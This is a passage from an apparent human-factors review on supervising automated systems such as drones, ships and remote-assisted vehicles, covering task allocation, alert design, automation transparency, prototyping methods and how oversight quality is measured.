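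Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, propose dividing an autonomous AI system into small units, each with a purpose and a way of working that people can understand. The supervisor would set the strategy and priorities and direct the units, instead of accepting or rejecting the output of one large system. To find suitable units, analysts start with the smallest subtasks in a hierarchical task analysis. They rate how clear each subtask's purpose is, how easily someone could follow how it works, and whether its size is manageable. If a subtask falls short, they move up a level in the hierarchy.

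In railway traffic control, identifying the trains that a disruption will affect at a given place and time would make a better unit of automation than "select the best rerouting strategy", which hides several actions and trade-offs. A controller can see which data the smaller unit uses and check the result. Working with such units would keep people active, as Fitts's report recommended, but directing many of them also takes work, and a controller might become the bottleneck during a major disruption. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system.

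### Automation since the 2012 interviews

The experts were looking 20 years ahead. Fourteen years later, automation already does much of the work they classed as human. Flytrex's remote pilots, for example, have a job close to the one the experts had to imagine.

Automation has also moved well beyond detection and assessment. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI automates all four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues' model at once. It can collect information, interpret it, choose a response and specify the action, often for people with no training in supervising it. Researchers do not yet know whether the trade-offs found with earlier automation apply to these users, or are larger or smaller for them.

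These systems can also improvise, recall huge numbers of facts and reason from examples, so Fitts's list of human strengths no longer separates people from machines as well as it did. Needing knowledge or an understanding of context is now a weaker reason to give a task to a person. Serious consequences are still a reason for human oversight but, as the Watchkeeper crash showed, they do not always justify leaving the decision to a person.

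In such cases, the time available for a takeover is a better guide. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) argues that situation awareness and practised skills become much more critical when an error requires a person to take over quickly. If a supervisor has several minutes, designers can let them choose the route and give them enough regular practice to remain able to do so. If the supervisor has only two seconds to avoid a collision, the automation has to act by itself, and the supervisor can contribute more by setting the safe distances before take-off.

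## Information requirements: what supervisor and automation must tell each other

Once designers have allocated a task, they can work out its information requirements, which are the items of information that have to pass between the supervisor and the automation. Suppose software will detect faults in a drone's engine and the supervisor will decide what to do about them. The software needs the engine readings and a definition of normal to compare them with. The supervisor needs to know what the software has found and how much it matters. The software may also need facts that only the supervisor has, for example that a delivery is urgent or that an odd manoeuvre is deliberate.

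A different division of tasks between supervisor and automation would change the list of information they need to exchange. For example, a supervisor who reviews every alert needs enough detail to rank the alerts, and one who can only veto the software's decisions must also know how much time is left to do so.

### The interviews with eight drone trainers

Cook and Smallman devoted the third stage of their study to this step. They limited it to detecting problems, where the experts had expected automation to help most. For a future anomaly detector (software that looks for departures from normal), they drafted a list of the information it should take into account and a list of what it should report, including the type, severity, impact and priority of each anomaly. Eight trainers from the US Air Force training centre then corrected both lists.

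A problem's type, severity, impact and priority are easy to confuse. For the drone with the failing engine, the type is overheating and the severity is how far the temperature is above normal. The impact is the effect on the mission, which may be small if the drone is about to land. The priority depends on what else needs the supervisor's attention, so software that monitors a single drone cannot determine it.

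The reports also had to let the supervisor check that the detector was working properly, because a screen without alerts looks the same whether all the drones are healthy or the detector has stopped.

The trainers then considered how quickly they would need each item. They consistently wanted to see the general type of anomaly and its severity at once. They were willing to look up other details, such as exactly how long a problem had lasted and how long it would probably continue. Designers can use these answers to decide what to put on the first screen and what to put a click away.

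However, the trainers were predicting their own behaviour in a job that nobody did yet. People may be as bad at predicting how often they will look something up as they are at judging their own perception. An extra click takes little effort when supervising one aircraft, but someone supervising ten might stop making it.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this worry. For each mission in the experiment, students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, with advice from software that was right 80% of the time. When they could choose between a basic and a fuller explanation of the advice, they chose the fuller one on 41% of missions. They did so more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. A supervisor might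 likewise leave the details unopened when an alert looks simple but the problem is dangerous, which is a good reason to show severity by default.

### The Reaper's altitude alert

A threshold alarm can be correct without giving a supervisor the information they need. The Reaper drone's altitude alert correctly indicates that the aircraft has crossed a limit, but it is the same whether or not the aircraft will correct itself, so the pilot cannot tell from it whether to act. The first three rows of the table come from Cook and Smallman, and the last two are illustrative.

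| | Aircraft in speed preference mode | Speed lever held back to save fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Present alert | Not close to assigned altitude | Not close to assigned altitude |
| Cause | The aircraft temporarily disregards its altitude | The lever is not fully forward |
| Will it correct itself? | Yes | No |
| What the pilot has to do | Make sure that it returns to its altitude | Move the lever or accept the deviation |
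| A more useful alert | Off altitude because of speed mode; should correct itself | Off altitude because of speed lever; will not correct itself |

The software would need the flight mode and lever position, as well as the altitude, to produce the better alerts. The system already has this data, and a short list of requirements would have shown what the alert was missing before anyone built it.

Switching off the alert whenever the aircraft is in speed preference mode would be a mistake, because a temporary deviation can still bring the aircraft too close to another one, and the prediction that it will correct itself could be wrong. A safer design would give the alert a low priority and raise that priority if the aircraft did not return to its altitude in the expected time. The software should also be able to report that the cause is unknown. An altitude deviation that fits neither explanation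 probably deserves more attention than one that fits either.

### What a detector has to take in

Ship traffic shows how much a detector may need to know. In 2018 the car carrier *Makassar Highway* left its planned route and ran aground off Sweden. Staff at a traffic centre on shore noticed only when the ship appeared to be lying still. Such centres monitor about 10% of the Swedish coast, so *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a concept for software that would monitor the rest.

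Researchers concluded from workshops with traffic operators and other experts that the software should compare a ship's course and speed with its voyage plan and with the usual behaviour of ships of its size and type. It should also use past data to recognise a particular ship's routine deviations. The voyage plan is essential because a ship that misses a turn may keep a steady course and speed, so no threshold on either would reveal the problem. The operators also listened for slow or unclear answers on the radio, which position data does not capture.

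Four operators tried a simulated version of the system, which warned them about two minutes before a grounding or collision and suggested a solution. They wanted 10 to 15 minutes, because they would have to contact the ship and make sure its crew acted. They also wanted to see the evidence for each detection, and proposed radio recordings and a way to go back through the preceding events. In the Navy experiments, instant replay was poor at helping people find changes. It may be more useful here, since the software has already detected the change and the operator only has to understand it, but Praetorius and colleagues did not test this.

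Only four people gave these views, and three of them had taken part in the earlier workshops. Still, they raised a problem that better data would not solve. They normally give ships information in advance, and felt that the detector would have them wait for something to go wrong and then react.

### Reactive and proactive monitoring

Smallman and Cook describe reactive and proactive monitoring as two task flows. They found essentially the same flows in process plants and drone operations.

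| | Reactive monitoring | Proactive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Watch current values without an explicit plan | Choose what to monitor and form a hypothesis, such as "the process is stable" |
| Detection | An alarm sounds when a value passes its limit | Key indicators begin to drift away from normal |
| Assessment | Find out the cause and urgency after the problem has developed | Predict whether the drift will become a problem |
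| Action | Respond under time pressure, often as more alarms arrive | Correct the drift while there is still time |
| Main weakness | Late or missed detection and hurried diagnosis | Slow detection if the indicators are the wrong ones |

Reactive monitoring can also make a plant run less efficiently. If operators act only on alarms, the process may spend much of its time near its limits instead of in its best condition.

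Choosing the wrong indicators is a serious risk because they can hide a fault. Suppose designers pick battery charge, speed and expected arrival time as the key indicators for a delivery drone. All three can look normal while the radio link is failing. In one respect, the supervisor is then worse off than someone with no plan, because the display makes everything seem fine. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping ordinary alarms for the readings that the main display leaves out.

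The comparison also slightly favours the proactive flow. Smallman and Cook based the reactive flow on what people did, but the proactive one is an ideal drawn from interviews, earlier research and military doctrine. Real supervisors would follow it less perfectly, especially because people cannot watch attentively for long when little happens. Displays that show trends may make drift easier to see, but with many vehicles the software will have to do much of the monitoring. It must then alert the supervisor to what it finds, and these earlier alerts can also be wrong.

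### Alarm flooding

A large number of vehicles can cause alarm flooding, in which alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them, even if each vehicle rarely gives an alert and none has a serious fault. Cook and Smallman warned that anomaly detectors could therefore add to the supervisor's workload and make monitoring more reactive.

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor has 12 vehicles with 20 indicators each. If each indicator gives one false alert every two days, the supervisor receives an average of 120 false alerts a day.

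- There are 12 × 20 = 240 indicators.
- They give 240 ÷ 2 = 120 false alerts a day, or five an hour.
- If there is also one real fault a day, which causes one alert, only 1 alert in 121 is genuine.

In an eight-hour shift, the supervisor would receive 40 false alerts, while a genuine one would come on average once in three shifts. A supervisor who dismissed every alert unread would therefore be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every fault. If each alert took two minutes to check, false alerts would take up ten minutes of every hour. In practice it could easily be worse, because alerts tend to come in bursts. For example, one gust of wind could set off alerts on several drones at once.

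Designers could raise the alarm limits, but this would also delay the genuine alerts. Giving the software more context is usually better. If it could recognise 90% of the false alerts as harmless, there would be 12 false alerts a day instead of 120, and 1 alert in 13 would be genuine. But if it also dismissed 10% of the real faults, the supervisor would miss about three a month without knowing it. The benefit of filtering therefore depends on how rarely it hides a real fault, which is hard to measure when faults are rare.

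More accurate sensors would not remove all the unnecessary alerts either, because some of them are correct. The Reaper in speed preference mode really is off its altitude, but the pilot only needs to make sure that it recovers.

### Transparency

Supervisors can judge an alert or a recommendation better if they know how the software arrived at it. Automation is transparent, in the sense most researchers use, when its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. For the Reaper, this would mean showing that the aircraft is off its altitude, that speed preference mode is the reason, and that it should soon return. (Some engineers use the word almost in the opposite sense, for automation so unobtrusive that the user seems to act directly on the world.)

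van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent displays. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the results depended on the person's task.

| Task | Experiments | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the software's proposals | 6 | Usually better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no change in workload; mixed results for speed |
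| Supervising and intervening | 5 | A moderate tendency towards better awareness and performance, with less workload |
| Only monitoring | 6 | No clear pattern |

This is encouraging for supervisors, but the evidence is limited. Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the work, and only five measured awareness, workload and performance together. Almost all the research concerns what automation should show people, and only one experiment used a model that also covers what automation needs to know about the person.

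*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic experiments in the review, which tested licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. In the first two experiments, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled. Operators responded faster, detected more deviations and reported less workload. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. In the third experiment, software ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. Operators with these screens detected fewer deviations than those without them. The screens may have drawn operators' attention away from the plant, but the automation also differed from that in the first two experiments, so the information's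 placement may not be the only cause.

A more statistical review was less favourable. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) identified 46 eligible experiments and compared their results where the designs were similar enough. One analysis combined ten studies but, as Rajabiyazdi explains in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, did not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. Nor did it show that transparency has no effect, since ten varied studies can easily leave the answer uncertain. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make transparency look better than it is.

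Results are more consistent across studies that use similar tasks. In their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people decided faster with a fixed, fuller display, but no more accurately. When they combined these results with their group's earlier studies of similar vehicle choices, more transparency led to faster, more accurate decisions and less workload. People in those studies made a series of separate choices. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* instead tested a task in which the situation kept changing, and transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance. Supervising drones in flight is closer to this second kind of task, so designers should not assume that the benefits will carry over.

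*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) still calls the evidence "promising but incomplete" and notes that some designs increase mental workload. For now, transparency is a reasonable starting point, but a team has to test its own design.

### Why more information is not always better

Remote supervisors need more information on screen because, unlike a ship's crew, they cannot feel the sea or hear the engine and know only what the sensors and displays provide. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *What factors may influence decision-making*, warn that supplying all this information could overload the operator, particularly one supervising several vessels. They cite a fatal accident in 1973, when an airliner hit a seawall at Boston's Logan Airport. The crew had been trying to interpret their automated flight director, an instrument that guides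 the pilot, and paid too little attention to altitude, heading and speed.

The form of the information can matter as much as the amount. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that a fuller display made people faster and reduced their workload, whereas some earlier studies had found slower decisions or no reduction in workload. The paper suggests that its icons and graphics were easier to take in than the text used in most other studies.

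Some information is also more useful before the work begins. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions between simulated ships. They followed the aid more and performed better when the instructions had described which features of the situation it considered. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result for confidence information in a vehicle task. Designers can therefore leave some explanations to training, where they take up no space on the screen.

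Explanations may also persuade people to accept bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues note that greater transparency sometimes makes people more inclined to agree with automation, so they become no better, or even worse, at rejecting its mistakes. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the effects of explanations from those of recommendations. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate, but worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. Extra information improved decision accuracy only when people also had a recommendation, so leaving out the recommendations would not have solved the problem.

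This is a reason for an anomaly detector to show the readings behind a conclusion as well as the conclusion. If the display shows the altitude along with "speed mode, should correct itself", the supervisor can check the conclusion against it. Showing the full history of every reading would give the supervisor more to check but less time to check it.

The same difficulty arises with software agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so its user has to review how it worked as well as what it produced. A complete record of the agent's steps would contain the evidence for this review, but reading it could take longer than doing the task by hand.

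## Prototypes: turning requirements into a workplace

Designers can learn from a list of information requirements that a drone supervisor needs to know how fast an engine is heating up, but not whether the supervisor will notice this on a crowded screen. To find out, they build a prototype, an incomplete version of the system that people can try before anyone builds the real one.

### From paper sketches to simulators

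Designers can choose between several kinds of prototype, which differ in how much of the future job people can try.

| Prototype | What designers can learn from it | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper sketch | Whether information is missing or steps are in the wrong order | Whether people notice changes |
| Clickable mock-up | Whether people find the right buttons and understand the procedure | How people divide their attention when the scene is moving |
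| Wizard of Oz | How people respond to automation that nobody has built yet | Whether engineers can build it, and how often it will be wrong |
| Simulator | How fast and accurately people work, and with how much effort | How people behave after months of routine, or when mistakes have real consequences |

Paper sketches are useful for discussing what a screen should show. Someone who knows the job can point out that the number of passengers is missing, and the designer can add it with a pen. A clickable mock-up, in which pressing a button brings up the next picture, also lets designers see whether people can follow a procedure. Neither is much use for studying attention, because a supervisor's main difficulty is noticing change, and these prototypes change only when someone turns the page or presses a button.

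In a Wizard of Oz test, an experimenter secretly plays the part of the automation, deciding which alerts or advice the participant sees and when. This is useful for supervisory systems because designers often have to settle the display before the automation is finished. But the experimenter knows in advance what will happen, information that real software would not have, so the simulated automation is only as unreliable as the experimenter chooses to make it.

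In a simulator, the scene moves and several things can compete for attention, so researchers can measure response times and count mistakes. Simulators take longer to build and change than mock-ups. Sessions last a few hours at most, and participants know that something will happen, unlike a supervisor on a quiet night shift.

### Trendicons

Smallman and Cook's trend symbols, called Trendicons, illustrate how a requirement becomes a display. Users of a plant mimic have to work out drift from memory, whereas each Trendicon summarises it in one small symbol. The table shows the design applied to the tank described earlier, whose level has risen from 50% to 68% without reaching the alarm level, with 50% taken as the normal level.

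| Feature of the Trendicon | What it shows | The rising tank |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, like the column of a thermometer | How far the value is from normal | Above normal |
| Triangle | Which way the value is moving | Upward |
| Bold outline | Whether the deviation is getting worse | Getting worse |
| Fill colour | Whether the value has reached an alarm state | Grey, since there is no alarm yet |

The symbol for a tank that had stood at 68% all day would lack the triangle and the bold outline, so the supervisor could tell the two tanks apart at a glance. The supervisor could also compare a dozen symbols much faster than a dozen graphs. Anyone who wanted the full history could zoom in from the symbol to the graph.

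This simplicity depends on someone defining what is normal and how steep a rise has to be before the software counts it as a trend. If the tank had a slow leak that stayed just below that limit, the symbol would look reassuring, while a graph of the past week might have shown the leak. The link to the underlying graph is therefore an important part of the design, although busy supervisors may seldom use it.

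### The Contextualized Trend Board

Smallman and Cook then adapted the idea for a military supervisor with several missions, who has less use for individual readings. Their Contextualized Trend Board has a row for each mission and columns that correspond roughly to the tasks of monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding.

| Column | Task it supports | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
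| Name, type and schedule | Monitoring | Which missions are under way, and what stage are they at? |
| Risk and importance | Detecting | Which mission needs attention first? |
| Key indicators, with trends and projections | Monitoring and detecting | Is the mission drifting from its objectives, and how bad will it get? |
| Relevant context, such as weather | Assessing | What might be causing the problem? |
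| Available courses of action | Deciding | What can I do about it? |

In Smallman and Cook's example, a large red bar draws attention to the risk of a communication mission. One of the mission's indicators, resilience, is getting worse, and a red edge on the right of its symbol indicates that it will probably become critical. The context column shows that the weather is affecting the mission and that the software has taken this into account, so the supervisor has a likely explanation before opening another screen. The layers below the board are for detailed diagnosis and intervention.

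Unlike the plant symbols, the board projects the future and includes context. It also addresses the complaint that the Reaper's altitude alert left the pilot to search several displays for the cause. But a plausible explanation can be wrong. If the radio is failing on a stormy day, a supervisor who sees the weather symbol may blame the weather and not check the radio. The board's projections also depend on software that can forecast the course of a mission, and the supervisor cannot easily tell whether a forecast is good.

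The 2013 paper does not report a test of either display. Smallman and Cook were refining the board with military experts, who are well placed to notice a missing column or an impractical course of action. But to find out whether supervisors would catch a deteriorating mission earlier with the board than with an ordinary display, a team would have to let missions deteriorate in a simulator, with some supervisors using each display. There were also good arguments for the same firm's Symbicons, but ordinary military symbols did just as well in the first test.

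### A Wizard of Oz test of ship monitoring

Praetorius and colleagues, a group of Swedish researchers, wanted software to watch unmonitored stretches of coast. They asked operators to judge such a detector before they had a working one. They first looked for accidents it might have prevented, starting with 759 incidents reported between 2016 and 2019. They removed injuries to individuals, small vessels and technical failures such as blackouts, for which a warning from shore would come too late. This left 35 groundings and five collisions. Only four of the 40 had been investigated thoroughly enough to show what an operator could have known and when.

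After workshops in which operators and other experts discussed recordings of real incidents, the researchers built a workstation with three screens. One showed current ship traffic along the whole coast, the second showed a sea chart, and the third gave details of the selected ship. The detector was imaginary, and the researchers ran two prepared scenarios, a grounding and a collision, from a control station in the same room. When the detector was supposed to have found something wrong, a text box appeared on the chart with a suggested solution. Four operators, one at a time, worked through the scenarios while thinking aloud.

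The operators asked for earlier warnings and more evidence, but they also raised problems that no change to the screen would solve. They are responsible only for their own area, and did not know whether they should leave it unattended to deal with an alarm from elsewhere. They would also need detailed knowledge of unfamiliar waters to give safe advice. After sending a warning, they would have to find out whether the ship's crew had received it and were acting on it. One operator thought an automatic message would be useful at four in the morning, when everyone is tired, because it could go out at once while the operator worked out what to say.

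A Wizard of Oz test is a cheap way to discover such problems before anyone pays to build a detector whose output has no clear recipient. Praetorius and colleagues planned to refine the concept by adding, for example, an interactive timeline of the events before an alarm and a way for ships to confirm messages, but had not yet done so.

The test was much less informative about daily use. The first ship ran aground within two minutes of the start, and the operators said they would have liked to see normal traffic first. Both alarms were genuine. A real detector would also produce false alarms, perhaps many for every ship in danger, and the operators' generally positive view of the concept might not last after a month of them. Praetorius and colleagues suggest a test station with live or historical data as one possible next step, which could help show whether it would.

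### The IMPACT task manager

Some faults in a design appear only when people use it to do a job. IMPACT, a US Air Force prototype control station, lets one person direct several air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a base. The operator calls "plays", as a sports coach does. For instance, if the operator calls for surveillance of a building, the software recommends a vehicle, plans its route and warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

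*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how feedback changed one part of the station, the task manager. This window showed the mission's tasks as icons, with the most urgent in the top row. The line around an icon was solid if the task belonged to the operator, dotted if it belonged to a teammate, and a mixture of dots and dashes if they shared it. Clicking an icon opened a second window that listed the task's steps and showed which were complete.

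Twenty-four people used the task manager on a simulated mission, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On average, they rated its look, its icons, its order of priority and the clarity of the next steps between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5. These ratings alone gave little reason to change the design, but the participants also made three requests, and the researchers redesigned the window to meet them.

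| Request | Change |
|---|---|
| See the progress of a task without opening another window | A bar under each icon, with one section per step that fills in when the step is complete |
| See which plays belong to which task | A different colour for each task, which its plays share |
| See at a glance who is doing what | Separate columns for the operator's own tasks and shared tasks, with teammates' tasks in further columns that the operator can open |

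The first request is a reason for caution about what Cook and Smallman learned from drone trainers, who expected to be content looking up some details when needed. The IMPACT participants had to open the second window repeatedly while vehicles waited for instructions, and they found it too slow. The two groups were judging different information, so the trainers may have been right about theirs, but a designer should let people use such a display under pressure before deciding which details should require a click.

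The third change was a compromise. Everyone wanted to be able to check on a teammate's tasks, but opinions differed on whether they should be on the screen all the time. Frost and colleagues hid them by default, which makes the window tidier. It may also mean that an operator takes longer to notice that a teammate is overloaded. When they published the redesign, they had not yet tested it, and proposed to compare it with the previous version. (Other researchers on the project compared the whole station with a baseline.)

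### A clickable workplace for remote assistance

The German Aerospace Center has developed a workplace for people who remotely assist automated vehicles through several rounds of design and testing. The first version was for driverless shuttle buses. In *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021) started by collecting situations in which a shuttle might need help, using videos of critical traffic encounters, interviews with control-centre staff, observations of their work, and brainstorming with experts on automated driving. They derived the requirements from these situations, drew a workplace on paper, and turned the drawing into a clickable mock-up.

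The mock-up represented seven screens. Three showed video from the shuttle. Below them, one screen showed details of the shuttle's condition and timetable, another listed disturbances, and a third showed a map. The seventh was a touchscreen on which the operator could set waypoints, the positions the shuttle should drive through.

Twelve employees of German public transport control centres, all with at least four years' experience, tried the mock-up over a video call because the pandemic ruled out a visit. They dealt with three disturbances: a steering fault that required them to guide the shuttle to a car park, a sensor that detected an obstacle where there was none, and a suitcase stuck in a door. On average they rated usability at 5.5 out of 7 and acceptance at about 4 out of 5. Their workload was low, between 3.5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 21, but their self-rated situation awareness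 was only about average. Kettwich and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the design was weak or because the mock-up was crude, since it showed still pictures instead of the video a real workplace would have.

As with the IMPACT task manager, the comments were more useful than the scores.

| What the staff wanted | What the researchers planned |
|---|---|
| Priority for urgent messages, such as passengers' emergency calls | Ranking by severity, with different colours |
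| A sound when a message arrives | A sound for top-priority messages only, so that it does not lose its effect or disturb colleagues |
| One click, instead of two, to accept a disturbance and start work on it | A single combined command |
| The shuttle's exact position | Street names, building numbers and landmarks |
| Cameras that they could move or zoom | Adjustable cameras and extra views to remove blind spots |

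The decision about the sound shows how a need can differ from a request. Two people asked to hear every new message, but a room full of operators who all heard every message would soon ignore them. The researchers therefore chose a different solution that served the same purpose.

Four people praised the workplace for spreading information over several screens, but others wanted fewer screens. The video was the most popular feature, with five mentions, as one would expect from naive realism. These comments don't show how many screens or how much video an operator needs.

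Kettwich and colleagues also suggested giving each operator more shuttles, because such a low workload might make them inattentive. The mock-up was a poor basis for this suggestion. Participants were likely to find the work undemanding because they handled one prepared disturbance at a time, with no other shuttles to watch and no passengers waiting for an answer.

### The seven-screen workplace

The researchers built the next version of the workplace at full size, with moving video from a driving simulation and still with seven screens, despite the requests for fewer. Using real screens addressed the main shortcoming of the mock-up, which had squeezed everything into pictures on one computer screen. Schrank and colleagues say they also used the control-centre staff's comments. One planned change, information about the state of the whole fleet, appears in the new version.

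The intended users had changed too. German law requires a Technical Supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in certain branches of engineering, so the researchers tested the workplace with 34 people aged 23 to 31 who met this requirement. Most had monitored technical systems before, such as aircraft, pumps or farm robots, but none were working operators. Because the two studies had different users and mostly different scenarios, comparing their scores would not show whether the design had improved.

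In each of three scenarios, the vehicle stopped and requested help. In the first, it had mistaken the reflection of buildings in a puddle for an obstacle, and the participant had to check the video and let the vehicle continue. In the second, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant set waypoints around it. In the third, the road was closed, and the participant chose another route.

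In some trials, participants also did a memory task that imitated the demands of a busier job. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that. The table compares trials without the memory task to trials with the harder version.

| | Puddle | Blocked lane | Closed road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request, without the memory task | 7 seconds | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |
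| Time to solve the problem, without / with the memory task | 33 / 34 seconds | 51 / 54 seconds | 46 / 54 seconds |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13), without / with | 7.8 / 5.9 | 7.7 / 6.1 | 7.4 / 5.9 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 21), without / with | 6.4 / 10.1 | 6.7 / 10.3 | 6.6 / 10.6 |

The memory task had no reliable effect on how quickly people accepted a request. It clearly raised workload and lowered awareness, although both stayed at moderate levels. Its effect on solution times is harder to interpret, because participants were reliably slower with the harder memory task than with the easier one, but not reliably slower than with no memory task. Practice may explain this. Everyone did the trials without a memory task first, so they had already solved each problem at least once before they also had to remember digits. This probably hid some of the slowdown from doing two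 tasks at once.

Schrank and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion about workload than the 2021 study had. A simple extra task made even routine problems more demanding, so they advised giving operators few duties at first and adding others gradually. Someone else might talk to passengers, for example. They thought one person could probably look after several vehicles, as long as no two needed help at the same time.

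### What a test without a rival design leaves unknown

Participants gave the seven-screen workplace 76 out of 100 for usability, which earlier research on the questionnaire places between "good" and "excellent". This is a sound reason to continue with the design. But neither this test nor the one in 2021 included another workplace, so the results do not show that this one is better than any alternative. It is also unclear whether half a minute is fast or slow for dealing with a puddle. Participants might have been just as fast at a cheaper workplace with three screens, or at one that engineers had designed around the data the vehicle already sends.

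The 2021 study mostly compared average ratings with the middle of the scale. This is a weak test, because people who try a researcher's prototype tend to be polite about it. The control-centre staff rated almost every feature as useful, so the ratings do not help a designer decide what to remove. Kettwich and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested testing several designs against each other or against an existing system.

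The researchers in the 2024 test also did not report how often people made the wrong decision, although they measured how long people took and how they felt. Adding a second design would not have filled this gap. Every participant had been taken through the same three scenarios beforehand, and the obstacle in the puddle was always a reflection. Someone who gave clearance without looking at the video would therefore have been correct, and faster than anyone who checked. To learn whether the workplace helps people judge a situation, the researchers would have needed some trials with a real obstacle in the puddle.

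The early tests were useful despite these limitations. Before paying for a larger experiment, the team needed to know whether people could operate the workplace at all, and it learned this from 12 people on a video call. However, a good score in such a test does not prove that the system is safe to use.

### Highlighting road users in fog

One idea from the 2024 test was to add visual aids to the video so that operators would notice the road users that mattered. The team developed this idea in a series of experiments. An automated vehicle also has sensors such as laser scanners, which can detect objects that the video does not show clearly. In an online study, the researchers coloured the laser scanner's points by type of object and laid them over the video, which improved viewers' awareness when visibility was low. They then tried drawing a three-dimensional box around each relevant road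 user instead.

In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) tested the boxes with the usual camera view from the driver's position and with views from above and behind the vehicle. The vehicle had stopped at a busy junction because it could not receive the traffic light's signal. The 37 participants had to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and press a button to make the vehicle turn left. They did this with and without boxes, with each camera view, in clear weather and in fog that cut visibility to 25 metres.

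| In fog | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle at the start of the turn | 19 metres | 26 metres |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−14 to 46) | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Self-rated mental workload (1 to 21) | 17.6 | 12.5 |

These differences are large, and unlike the earlier results they come from comparing two designs on the same task. They also agree with a 2025 experiment in which the boxes reduced collisions, particularly in fog. In clear weather the collision rate was about 0.11, and the published averages imply that the boxes made little difference to it. The boxes are therefore best understood as a replacement for what fog hides rather than a general improvement to the video.

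Participants took an average of 28 seconds to decide with the boxes and 23 seconds without them. Schrank and colleagues think participants may have been more careful with the boxes because they could see all the traffic they had to wait for, but the extra shapes may also have taken time to process. When the vehicle is stationary, a five-second delay is worth accepting for fewer collisions, but a company that judged its operators by speed would have rated the safer display as worse.

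On average, the camera view made no reliable difference to collisions, awareness, workload or usability. But in fog without boxes, the collision rate ranged from 0.23 to 0.65 depending on the view, with the driver's view in between. With boxes, it was 0.12 for all three views. A team that had tested the views only in good weather, or only with boxes, would have concluded that the choice hardly matters, when it may matter a great deal if the boxes fail.

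The experiment did not include such a day. No box was ever missing or misplaced, although fog can interfere with a vehicle's other sensors as well as its cameras. A participant who has learned to wait until there are no boxes may turn in front of a cyclist the sensors missed. Even under the best conditions, the 2026 study found collision rates that would be intolerable on a real road. Schrank and colleagues acknowledge that people may have taken risks because crashing had no consequences for them. This should affect the absolute rates more than the difference between the two displays, since the same people used both.

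Schrank's doctoral dissertation, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* (2026), brings this work together. Its overall findings are consistent with those of the separate studies. Participants could do the job with the prototype. The augmented video improved their performance and reduced their workload, especially in poor visibility, but the alternative camera views had no major effect.

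Schrank proposes that a later version should adapt to the situation or to the operator's state, for example by adding boxes in fog. This fits the finding that the boxes helped only when visibility was poor, and it would keep the screen clear at other times. But an adaptive display is itself automation, and the operator would have to know whether a road without boxes was empty or the software had not switched them on.

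## What counts as better oversight and how it is measured

Drawing boxes around road users reduced collisions in fog but made people slower, so whether the boxes improved oversight depends on what oversight is for. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which monitors privacy in EU institutions, also looks for "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Serious harm is too rare to measure in most tests, so researchers have to measure the steps that prevent it.

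Oversight improves when supervisors catch more of the real problems, catch them in time, intervene correctly, and seldom intervene when nothing is wrong. A good result on one of these can hide a bad result on another. The crew of Watchkeeper WK050, for example, acted quickly but wrongly. A supervisor who recalled every drone at the first gust would never miss a dangerous wind, but the drones would deliver very few parcels.

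### Usability, satisfaction, workload and trust

Designers often measure whether people find a display easy to use, like it, trust it and feel comfortable with the workload. These are good qualities, but people using a display that has all of them can still miss serious errors.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) give an example from nutrition in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others encouraged people to think first by having them wait 30 seconds, make their own choice or ask for the suggestion.

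| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion delayed or shown on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
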